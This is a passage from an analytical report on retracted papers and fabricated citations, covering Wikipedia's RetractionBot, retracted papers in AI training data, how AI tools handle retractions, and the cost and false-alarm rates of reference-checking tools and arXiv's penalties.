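| RetractionBot had flagged the citation | 2.34 |
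| The retracted paper was free to read | 1.68 |
| The page had described the paper as disputed from the start | 1.63 |
| The paper had more mentions on Twitter/X | 1.62 |
| The page belonged to more Wikipedia categories | 1.27 |
| The paper had more academic citations | 0.85 |

The ratios for mentions, categories and academic citations are for an increase of one standard deviation. The effect of Twitter/X mentions faded with time. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference.

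RetractionBot looks for retracted papers cited on Wikipedia and adds a warning, mainly in the reference list. Shi and colleagues did not count this warning as a correction, because many readers never look at the references. An editor still has to decide whether the sentence that relied on the paper can stay. Under this strict definition, some of the 278 "uncorrected" citations presumably carry the bot's warning.

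The comparison also had to allow for the delay before the bot flags a citation. An editor may remove a citation in the first week, before the bot can flag it, so directly comparing flagged with unflagged citations would understate the bot's effect. The researchers therefore counted each citation as unflagged until the day the bot flagged it and as flagged from then on. The result is still observational, since nobody chose the flagged citations at random. But a warning on a specific reference could plausibly prompt an editor to act when a notice on a journal's website had not.

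### Retracted papers in AI training data

The text that developers use to train a language model may include a retracted paper but not its retraction notice. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, matching them by title and year. About 12,200 of them, roughly a third, were in the collection. In a checked sample of 145 of these, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. If that rate holds for all 12,200, a model trained on peS2o could learn from about 9,700 retracted papers as if they were sound science.

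Gracia wrote down the method and predictions for each step in advance and set a pass mark for checks on random samples. The rule for matching retracted papers failed its check, with 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia kept the rule, measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct, and based the estimate of 12,200 on that result. Using the new measurement seems sound for a count of this size. The 79% figure is less certain because the sample was small and an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the reading.

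A model trained on a retracted paper will not necessarily repeat its findings. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested what three models had learned about retractions. Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, and asked whether each one had been retracted. The models had no web access, but their training data extended to at least nine months after the last of these retractions, so there was a fair chance that it covered them.

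OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 19. When a model answered that a paper was not retracted, the reason it gave was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas chance alone would have produced an average of about 0.5. The models evidently had information about some retractions from their training, but could seldom apply it to the paper they were shown.

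False alarms were rare. Thelwall also gave the models tens of thousands of papers that no journal had retracted, and only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers on the full texts wrongly reported a retraction. In one of these, the model invented an entire retraction notice for a mathematics paper, with allegations of plagiarism and a reference to COPE's guidelines. If a chatbot reports a retraction, an editor should look for the notice on the journal's site.

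### AI tools with access to the web

Many commercial AI tools can search the web, where they could find a retraction notice. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 retracted articles about stem cells. In the summer of 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools about the topics of 21 other retracted papers, according to the excerpt on beSpacific.

| Tool | Retracted papers in the test | Used in answers | Used with the retraction noted |
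|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93 | 74 | 47 |
| Grok 3 | 93 | 69 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 1 | 0 |
| Consensus | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 | 17 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Elicit | 21 | 5 | 0 |

The tools made for research did worse at noting retractions than the general chatbots. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports a similar result. It tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 correctly across all the tasks. Three tools sold for scientific use, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, handled none correctly. Some of the companies whose tools MIT Technology Review tested have since improved their retraction data, and developers have released newer models, so current products may do better.

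AI tools can fail to mention a retraction even when it is marked on the paper they are given. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages to several tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Elicit, and asked for a summary. They summarised the paper without a warning. They tended to notice the stamp only when asked whether the paper was retracted, so users who don't already suspect a retraction may not be warned.

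*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for measuring this failure:

*R* = 1 − *U* / max(1, *S*)

*S* is the number of citations that a tool uses to support its claims, and *U* is how many of those are retracted papers cited without a warning. The "max" only prevents division by zero. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them an unflagged retracted paper, scores 0.95. According to the paper, a tool drawing broadly on PubMed could score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retracted papers are rare. The score is useful only if the questions come from subjects with many retractions.

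### Does a label help?

Gracia turned from science to European Union law to see how models handle a corrected error. When an EU act contains a mistake, the Official Journal publishes a corrigendum with the correct wording. Researchers can then compare the wrong version with the right one, which a retraction usually doesn't allow.

Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on such a correction and put them to five models without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 168 gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the other 127, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. For instance, all five models answered that a particular laboratory test for plastics in contact with food was optional, as the act had originally stated. The corrected text makes the test mandatory.

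The 45% error rate is for questions about law, not retracted papers, and with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between 31% and 60%. It is also close to the error rate expected from guessing between the two versions. Gracia asked no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so we don't know how often these models would have been wrong about ordinary legal text. Most of the wrong answers concerned changes to a provision's scope, where it is most debatable whether the correction is serious.

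In the second, more informative test, Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original act or the corrigendum, those four models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose correctly 65% of the time.

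This is good evidence that larger models can use a correction when it is given to them and labelled as one. The task was easy, since a corrigendum by definition replaces the original text and the label was in the question itself. Nobody has shown that the same label in training data would have the same effect. Gracia also compared a model trained on legal texts with the model it was built from, and predicted that the legal model would prefer the erroneous wording more often. It did not, so the study does not establish that the models learned their wrong answers from the collections it examined.

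Other weaknesses affect the whole study. Six checks failed, and Gracia repaired, replaced or abandoned the measurements concerned. Claude did all the reading and judging, and most of the checks on its readings were further readings by Claude, which would tend to repeat its mistakes. An anonymous law student reviewed the legal examples and a few other items, but no human reviewed the rest. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells knowledge tools to businesses, so Loxyn stands to gain if people worry about uncorrected errors. The paper does report its failed checks and predictions openly, and the data are public. The count of retracted papers and the labelling test are more reliable than the 45% figure.

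### Attaching the notice to every record

If labels help, each copy of a paper needs one that both people and software can read. That first requires a complete list of retractions. In September 2023 Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database and made it free to use. According to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), Crossref had about 14,000 retractions from publishers at the time, and Retraction Watch had 43,000. Without duplicates, the combined list had about 50,000, so only some 7,000 were on both lists.

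Retraction Watch's staff find retractions on publishers' websites, in PubMed and elsewhere, and check each entry by hand. Their database can keep a record that a publisher no longer shows. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) gives the example of ACM, a computing society that keeps removed articles in an archive closed to the public.

Since 2025 Crossref has also supplied the data through its API, which other programs use to query its records. According to Crossref, the record of a retraction notice contains a field with the DOI of the retracted paper, the date, and whether the information came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. A program that has a paper's DOI can therefore find the notice without reading either document. The webinar *Exploring Retraction Watch Data in Crossref* (2025) presents one tool that uses the data, Guillaume Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener.

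NISO's recommended practice covers how publishers should handle their own copies of a retracted paper and how databases should respond when notified. Publishers should put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to begin with that word. They should watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on its first page, and make the retraction notice free to read. The paper and its notice should link to each other. Publishers should also notify the databases and archives that received the paper, and consider telling preprint servers, the authors' institutions and whoever reported the problem.

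Where feasible, NISO also wants publishers to notify people whose work relied heavily on a paper before its retraction, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. Those people then decide whether to change their work. If someone had done this for the blood pressure trial, earlier documents that relied on it might carry a warning. All of these recommendations are optional, however, and a publisher with thousands of old retractions has many records to update.

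Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store papers and build reference lists, can flag retractions on saved copies that publishers can't reach. Zotero, for example, checks a user's library against Retraction Watch's data and marks retracted papers, including PDFs saved years before the retraction. Publishers can also add a "Check for updates" button to a paper through Crossref's Crossmark service, but a reader has to click it.

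These alerts are only as current as the list behind them. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on Zotero's forum, describes a paper that Zotero still did not flag at the end of March 2026, although its publisher had marked it as retracted at Crossref on 1 December 2025. The user who posted it suspected that Zotero relied only on Retraction Watch's list and ignored retractions that only the publisher had reported. This is one person's experience with one paper, but two lists that only partly overlap would produce this kind of gap.

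Gracia suggests extending the same approach to training data. If each document in a collection had a field pointing to its retraction notice or correction, the people who build the collection could drop the document, replace it or add a warning. Crossref already holds the retraction data. The field would not change models that have finished training, so tools that search the web would still need to check a paper's status when they answer.

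### Why an invented reference is harder to withdraw

All of these remedies need a record of the retracted paper. Crossref's notices point to a DOI, Zotero looks for the paper in a list, and RetractionBot looks for it on Wikipedia pages. An invented reference has no DOI of its own, no publisher and no entry in any registry, so there is no paper for a journal to retract.

When a cited paper does not exist, journals can only correct or retract the papers that cite it. When the *International Dental Journal* replaced the false *Nature* reference credited to Cabanac, it attached its notice to the dental paper. That notice would not have alerted readers of another journal that had published the same invented reference. Each citing paper needs its own correction, and someone has to find them all first. For the nonexistent education paper credited to Ben Williamson, that could mean writing to dozens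 of journals.

Automated retraction checks can also pass invented references. If an invented reference carries a real paper's DOI or PubMed number, the program will look up the real paper, find no retraction, and report no problem. If the reference has no identifier, the program will find no retraction notice, and a poorly designed one could report that as a clean result too. The program needs to confirm that the cited work exists and matches the reference before checking whether it has been retracted.

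A public register of confirmed invented references could fill part of this gap. Each entry could give the false title, the people named as authors and the papers known to cite it, and a program could search new manuscripts for the title. This would help with invented references that authors copy from one another, such as the one that began as a sample entry in Elsevier's instructions. It would do little about a reference that a chatbot makes up once, for one author, because the register could list it only after someone had found it. The search could also miss a title whose wording had changed slightly. Entries would need careful checking, since authors would find it very hard to defend a real work listed by mistake.

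## Which checkpoints catch fabricated content, and at what cost

A check can catch fabrication only in the material it examines. A program that looks up references cannot detect an invented quote from a politician in a newspaper article, and a video call with a freelancer does not show an editor whether the books the freelancer recommends exist. Even a check that examines the right material is of little use if it raises too many false alarms for staff to handle.

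The table grades nine checkpoints by how much of each kind of fabrication they catch. "None" means the check does not examine that kind of item. A dagger (†) marks a grade based on individual cases or on how the check works, because nobody has measured how much it catches. The grades for peer review and reader reports describe current practice, while the others assume someone does the check in full.

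| Checkpoint | Works that do not exist | Invented quotations | Invented people | Misused references | Who does it, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own check | Most† | Most† | Some† | Most† | The author; about two hours for 40 references |
| Identity and payment checks | None | None | Some† | None | Commissioning editor or accounts staff; minutes per contributor |
| Tracing every quotation | Some† | Most† | Some† | Some† | Fact-checker or desk editor; minutes per quotation |
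| Reading bought-in content | Most† | Few† | Few† | Few† | Syndicate or buyer; minutes per page |
| Automated reference lookup | Most | None | None | None | Journal staff; mainly the time spent on false alarms |
| Peer review | Few | Few† | Few† | Some† | Unpaid reviewers |
| AI-text detection | None | None | None | None | Editor; cheap to run, but someone must check every flagged text |
| Audits of published work | Some | Some† | Some† | Few† | Researchers or publishers; weeks of checking by hand |
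| Reader reports | Some† | Few | Few† | Few† | Readers for nothing; staff must investigate |

Almost all the measured grades concern references, because researchers can count them. The grade for reader reports of invented quotations comes from Scott Maier's surveys, which found that few sources reported ordinary newspaper errors.

### Checks that depend on writers and editors

The author is often the only person who knows where every item came from, so the author's own check could catch almost anything. Checking 40 references at three minutes each takes two hours, or less if the author checks only those an AI tool suggested. But an editor cannot see whether the author did the check, and the writers in the newsroom cases skipped it.

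A publication can ask writers for a link with every reference and a recording or source passage with every quotation, so that an editor can check a few at random. In *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*, Tornoe argues that publishers need clear rules on how and where writers may use AI, but rules alone did not stop the fabrications at King Features or Ars Technica.

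Tracing quotations to their sources is the most reliable way to catch invented ones. For a short article with ten quotations, this takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. Steven Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, and checking them at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 67 hours, or roughly two weeks. Those times are guesses, and interviews take longer to check when the writer kept no recording. But about 30 people worked on the book, so two more weeks of one person's time seems reasonable. Opening the sources would also have shown where the book misrepresented a real work.

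Reading pages bought from a syndicate is useful only if the editor looks things up, because the invented books in the "Heat Index" guide sounded like books their supposed authors would write. Searching for the guide's 15 titles would have taken perhaps 15 minutes. It makes more sense for the syndicate to do this once than for every customer to repeat it, but a newspaper that relies on the syndicate should ask what it checked.

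Identity checks take a few minutes per new contributor. Invoices exposed fake writers at the Mississippi Free Press and raised suspicions at Wired, but only after publication. Asking for payment details when commissioning a piece would move this check before publication at no extra cost.

Academic publishing needs identity checks too. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on supposed researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author; previously, an academic email address was enough (Gault, 2026, 404 Media). The endorsement covers only the person submitting the paper, not the co-authors. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that people with no connection to a research collaboration have listed it as an author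 without telling it. An automatic email asking every listed author to confirm would catch many of these cases, though an invented co-author could have a working email address.

### A year of reference lookup at one journal

Automated lookup is the only checkpoint with enough figures to estimate a journal's workload. A journal that publishes 1,000 papers a year with 40 references each would have 40,000 references to check. A program would search public indexes for every title, and staff would check by hand any it could not find.

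Zhao and colleagues had 1.54% of references unmatched before their final Google Scholar search, and estimated that 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central were invented in August 2025. Applied to this journal, those rates give:

- 40,000 × 1.54% = 616 references for staff to check
- 40,000 × 0.27% = 108 invented references among them
- 616 × 3 minutes = 1,848 minutes, or about 31 hours a year

Staff would therefore spend about 17 minutes per invented reference found and less than two minutes per paper published. About five in six of the references they checked would be real.

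The two rates come from different samples. The 1.54% covers all four archives in the study from January 2020 onwards, including preprints in physics and the social sciences, while the 0.27% covers one month in a biomedical library. A journal could have twice as many unmatched references, which would double the hours even if no more of them were fabricated. Three minutes is also a low estimate for checking a reference to an obscure book or an article in another language. At ten minutes per reference, the work would take 103 hours.

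The estimate leaves out the correspondence after the check. If the 108 references were spread as in the Lancet audit, at about 1.4 per affected paper, the editor would have to write to about 75 sets of authors. Checking at submission also takes longer than checking accepted papers. A journal that accepts a quarter of its manuscripts would receive 4,000 a year and need about 123 hours to check them. But it would not send reviewers manuscripts with invented references, and rejected manuscripts probably contain more of these references than accepted ones, as they did on arXiv.

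This check does not catch misused references. Finding them by hand would mean opening all 40,000 cited works, which at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for four full-time employees. Publishers are starting with references that do not exist because checking for those takes only 31 hours.

### False alarms decide whether a tool is usable

Many journals would buy or download a checking tool rather than build one as Zhao and colleagues did. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested such tools on 2,526 references. The real references came mostly from papers at five machine-learning and AI conferences. The false ones covered 14 kinds of error, from made-up DOIs to a real paper listed under someone else's name.

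The table shows the share of false references that each tool caught in their main test set and the share of real ones that it wrongly flagged. The last two columns apply those shares to the journal above, which has 108 invented references and 39,892 real ones, at three minutes per flag.

| Method | False references caught | Real references flagged | Real references flagged in a year | Staff hours |
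|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only whether the DOI works | 22% | 4.3% | 1,715 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 48% | 5.0% | 1,995 | 102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | 92% | 16.1% | 6,423 | 326 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 47.8% | 19,068 | 959 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no lookup | 91% | 70.2% | 28,004 | 1,405 |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 1,476 | 79 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 catch almost the same share of false references, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would take more than four times as many hours. Invented references are so rare that false alarms account for nearly all the work. Kim and colleagues assumed that 2% of references are false, several times the PubMed Central estimate. Even at that rate, the best models found one false reference in every six to ten flags, and the worst found fewer than one in every 35.

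Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of fabricated references it caught from 84% to 97%, but it still flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it, but every database is missing some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when all the databases lack it or when its details contradict a record, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person.

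Their best system first runs bibtex-updater, a program with fixed rules that labels each reference as verified, false or uncertain. A language model then looks up only the uncertain ones. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which introduces a checking system called CiteTracer, reports that most other detectors offer no "uncertain" verdict. Those detectors have to guess about real works that the indexes lack.

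The hours in the table are rough estimates. Researchers made most of the false references in the test by altering real ones, and rewording the instructions to a model changed its false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results also depend on what counts as a false reference. If a real paper listed under the wrong conference does not count as false, flagging it becomes a false alarm, and bibtex-updater alone beats the two-step system.

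Tools did worse on whole documents. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five free checkers on three documents with 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 problematic ones. At these rates, a checker would flag at least a quarter of the sound references a journal publishes. The test was small, and 26 of the problematic references came from one document. Some of the errors occurred because the tools misread reference lists in PDF files.

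A journal can avoid that problem by collecting references as structured data, with a DOI for each work that has one. This would also expose some fabricated references. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an AI research assistant, cites a test across 931 papers in which AI systems got DOIs wrong more often than any other detail. A missing DOI is weak evidence of fabrication, though, because only 46% of the real references in Kim and colleagues' test had one.

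Staff also need to check the flags before they write to anyone. Kim and colleagues write that "a flag from any verifier is an accusation against a named author". *Testing Our Foundations* found that most of the suspicious references in computing education papers were bad transcriptions, legitimate variants or ordinary irregularities. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), researchers used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that their own program had classed as invented, and found that 8 were real.

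### Peer review and AI-text detection

Peer review costs a journal little money, but it takes up the time of unpaid experts. It is also poor at catching invented references. About 85% of the invented references in the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues studied remained in the published versions, and GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

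Conferences have begun using software to catch fabricated content. ICLR 2026 ran an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications before review, but it also reported a significant false-positive rate. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of its accepted 2026 papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent works. By then, reviewers had already spent time on those papers.

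Reviewers have a better chance of catching misused references, because an expert may know what a cited paper found. Nobody has measured how often they do. Still, it seems wasteful to ask them to search for titles, which a program can do, when they may be the only people in the process able to judge the claims.

AI-text detectors are useful for measuring AI use across large collections, but they do not catch any of the four kinds of fabricated content by themselves. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review articles in computer science, blaming AI-written submissions. Antoniak (2026) used two detectors to examine that decision in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. Reviews had a higher share of AI-generated papers than other research articles, but the other articles, which arXiv still accepts, included almost six times as many AI-generated papers. The rule could cut submissions in the Computers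 and Society subfield by half.

### Finding misused references

To detect a misused reference, a program has to identify the claim the reference is meant to support, obtain the cited paper, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict. Many papers are behind paywalls, and an abstract is often not enough, since it may omit the result in question or state it more strongly than the paper does.

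Zhao and colleagues think misused references are more common than invented ones and describe reliable detection as an open problem. They cite several research projects, including *BibAgent* (2026), a system of AI agents that traces citations that misrepresent their sources. The benchmarks described above do not measure how well tools detect misuse, because Kim and colleagues and *CiteAudit* tested only bibliographic details. The *CiteAudit* researchers also complain that most existing checkers are proprietary and their methods undisclosed, so a publisher cannot easily find out what a clean report covers.

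AI judges do not yet seem reliable enough to reject papers over misused references, since the two in Jeong's test of biomedical agents disagreed about how many were misused. A journal could still use one to choose which citations a person should read. It could start with the few that the main conclusion depends on, because ten minutes on each of those is easy to justify.

### Audits, readers and citations of retracted work

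An audit of published work can reveal patterns that no editor would see in a single manuscript. In the Lancet audit of biomedical papers, two authors appeared on eleven papers from the same surgical journal that together contained 15 invented references, according to The Decoder. The auditors saw this as a sign of a paper mill. But an audit comes after readers have used the papers, and publishers still have to act on the findings, which they had seldom done.

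Sakai and colleagues saved time in their audit of conference papers by moving on from each paper once they had confirmed one invented reference. This is sensible for counting affected papers, but a journal choosing between a correction and a retraction needs to check the whole reference list.

Institutions spend nothing on reader reports until they arrive, and readers can catch problems that no program looks for. arXiv lets readers file complaints about papers that got past its screening.

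Another warning sign is a reference to a retracted paper. Guillaume Cabanac's Feet of Clay Detector lists articles with such references, and he has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, tested how well these references predict retraction. He took 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that had not been retracted by the end of January 2024 and counted how many already retracted papers each one cited. He then checked which of the 10.5 million were retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. He fixed the method and the scores before looking at the outcomes.

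| Retracted papers cited | All papers: share retracted later | Without review articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| One | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| Two | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| Three or four | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| Five or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Mohasel Arjomandi added the last column after seeing the outcomes. Reviews make up 70% of the papers that cite five or more retracted works, and journals almost never retract them.

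Journals that retract many papers at once could by themselves create a link between citing retracted work and later being retracted, because papers in the same journal often cite each other. The analysis therefore compared papers only with others from the same journal and year. The combined odds ratio was 2.99 (95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.27). Because retraction is rare, this means papers that cited retracted work were about three times as likely to be retracted later as comparable papers that did not.

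Citing a retracted paper is a weak sign that a paper will itself be retracted. Of the 4,323 papers that journals later retracted, 3,640 (84%) had cited no retracted paper. Of the 218,561 papers that had cited one, journals retracted 683, or about one in 320, so an editor who spent an hour on each flagged paper would need about 320 hours to reach one of them. Selecting the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references was more efficient, but found only nine that journals later retracted, or 22 with reviews excluded.

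The best predictor of retraction also changed over time. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting point back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the journal's retraction rate worked much better, and 68 of the 1,000 papers it ranked highest were retracted. With a starting point of January 2024, after the wave had passed, the same method's top 1,000 included one retracted paper.

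The test provides little direct evidence about AI fabrication. Many of the papers predate ChatGPT, journals retracted them for all kinds of reasons, and counting retractions within three years misses papers that deserve retraction but have not been retracted. Editors can still check for citations of retracted papers with little extra work, because a program that matches references can check their retraction status at the same time. The author can then explain or remove the citation, which is worth doing whether or not the rest of the paper is sound.

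Mohasel Arjomandi also measured how far a retraction reduces citations. He compared 11,788 papers retracted from 2000 to 2021 with others from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second. Retraction therefore reduces citations, but slowly and incompletely, since the papers still received about two citations each in the second year. This is a reason to spend money on checks before publication.

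### What publishers and arXiv do now

Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch. It usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small share of the list or seriously affect the work's integrity. The policy is proportionate, but it did not prevent the publisher's education journal from running an editorial by its own editors with at least nine faulty references. An author whose manuscript is returned may also replace an invented reference with whatever real paper looks closest, even if that paper doesn't support the claim. The publisher could reduce that risk by asking for the supporting passage in the new source.

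Renee Hoch told Retraction Watch that PLOS is "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening". Five other large publishers did not answer in the short time available. Maxim Topaz and the other Lancet auditors want publishers to check references automatically before peer review begins, and to recheck what they have already published.

arXiv has gone further than most journals because it has a heavier load and fewer checks. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the policy, gave as examples invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary.

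After a one-year ban, authors can post on arXiv only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson described a milder version to CERN Courier in July. Suspended authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them, some must then submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. An algorithm identifies suspect papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone listed them without their consent. When a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

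On 1 October arXiv also limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the limit. The cap is meant to protect volunteer moderators, because a small group of prolific authors was using up their time. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, accepts that the load is heavy, with almost 9,000 support tickets in September, but objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. The cap does not detect invented references, and it makes an honest researcher with three finished papers wait. It could still help if moderators use the time they save to check reference lists.

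### Do penalties change behaviour?

Nobody appears to have measured whether arXiv's ban has reduced invented references. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, nine months before the ban. A fair test would compare arXiv with a preprint server that kept its old rules over the same period, because newer models may invent fewer references, which would lower the numbers on both servers.

Early figures on the submission cap are not encouraging. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it.

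Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban on a large scale. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals, and Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of affected manuscripts a year. He argues that authors have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin is more positive about the ban, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills. She thinks research has plenty of rules but too few ways to enforce them.

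A rough calculation supports Richardson's concern. Suppose checking references takes an author two hours, and the author would work 200 hours to avoid a ban. Skipping the check is then worthwhile unless it carries more than a 1% chance of a ban. If one unchecked list in ten contains an invented reference and arXiv catches one in twenty of those, the chance is 0.5%, and a purely calculating author would not check. Doubling the ban's length or catching twice as many cases might change that, but catching more cases would also keep out more invented references. These numbers are hypothetical, and many authors would check anyway out of professional pride.

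Penalties also work poorly on people who do not know about them or have little to lose. On arXiv, 32% of the last-named authors on papers with unmatched references had published nothing before 2023. A newcomer may not have heard of the ban, and someone who plans to post only one paper loses little from it. A message on the submission page listing the references the program could not find would reach both. It would let honest authors correct mistakes when they are easiest to fix. Dishonest authors could use it to test fabricated references, so staff would still need to check samples.

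### Do the tools keep up as models improve?

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the hard part is testing new tools and getting them into daily use, because of "their short useful lifetime" as AI changes and authors react. This applies most to software that looks for signs of AI writing. Checking whether a cited paper exists depends less on how well the model writes.

Checkers that rely on a language model's own knowledge go out of date. When Kim and colleagues tested models on papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate on real references rose from 41% to 76%, because it treated unfamiliar papers as suspect. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were trained on more recent data, stayed about the same. The services themselves can also change. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the real references in the main test in May 2026, and the same model flagged 15% in September. A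 journal using such a service should regularly test it on a fixed set of known references.

Databases can also become less reliable for checking references. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already have a Google Scholar entry because other papers cite them. A checker that accepts any Google Scholar entry will therefore miss more fabricated references each year.

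Changes in writing tools should reduce the number of invented references. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an AI system that looks up every reference instead of writing it from memory. It plans a few searches, retrieves papers from Semantic Scholar, ranks them by citation count and keeps 8 to 15. If that fails, it tries OpenAlex, then Google Scholar. Tay checked 100 references and concluded that dedicated academic search tools, such as Consensus and Elicit, almost never invent works. These tools still cite real papers for claims that the papers do not support. Ranking by citations does not solve this, because a highly cited paper on the right subject may not contain the result it is cited for.

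If such tools cut invented references by nine tenths, the journal in the example would have only about 11 a year. Lookup would still flag the same 508 real references, so staff would spend about 26 hours finding those 11, or more than two hours on each. In the same time, at ten minutes per citation, staff could read the sources behind about 156 randomly chosen citations. If one in ten misused its source, they would find about 16. The journal would then do better to run the lookup only on manuscripts that look careless and spend most of the time reading sources.
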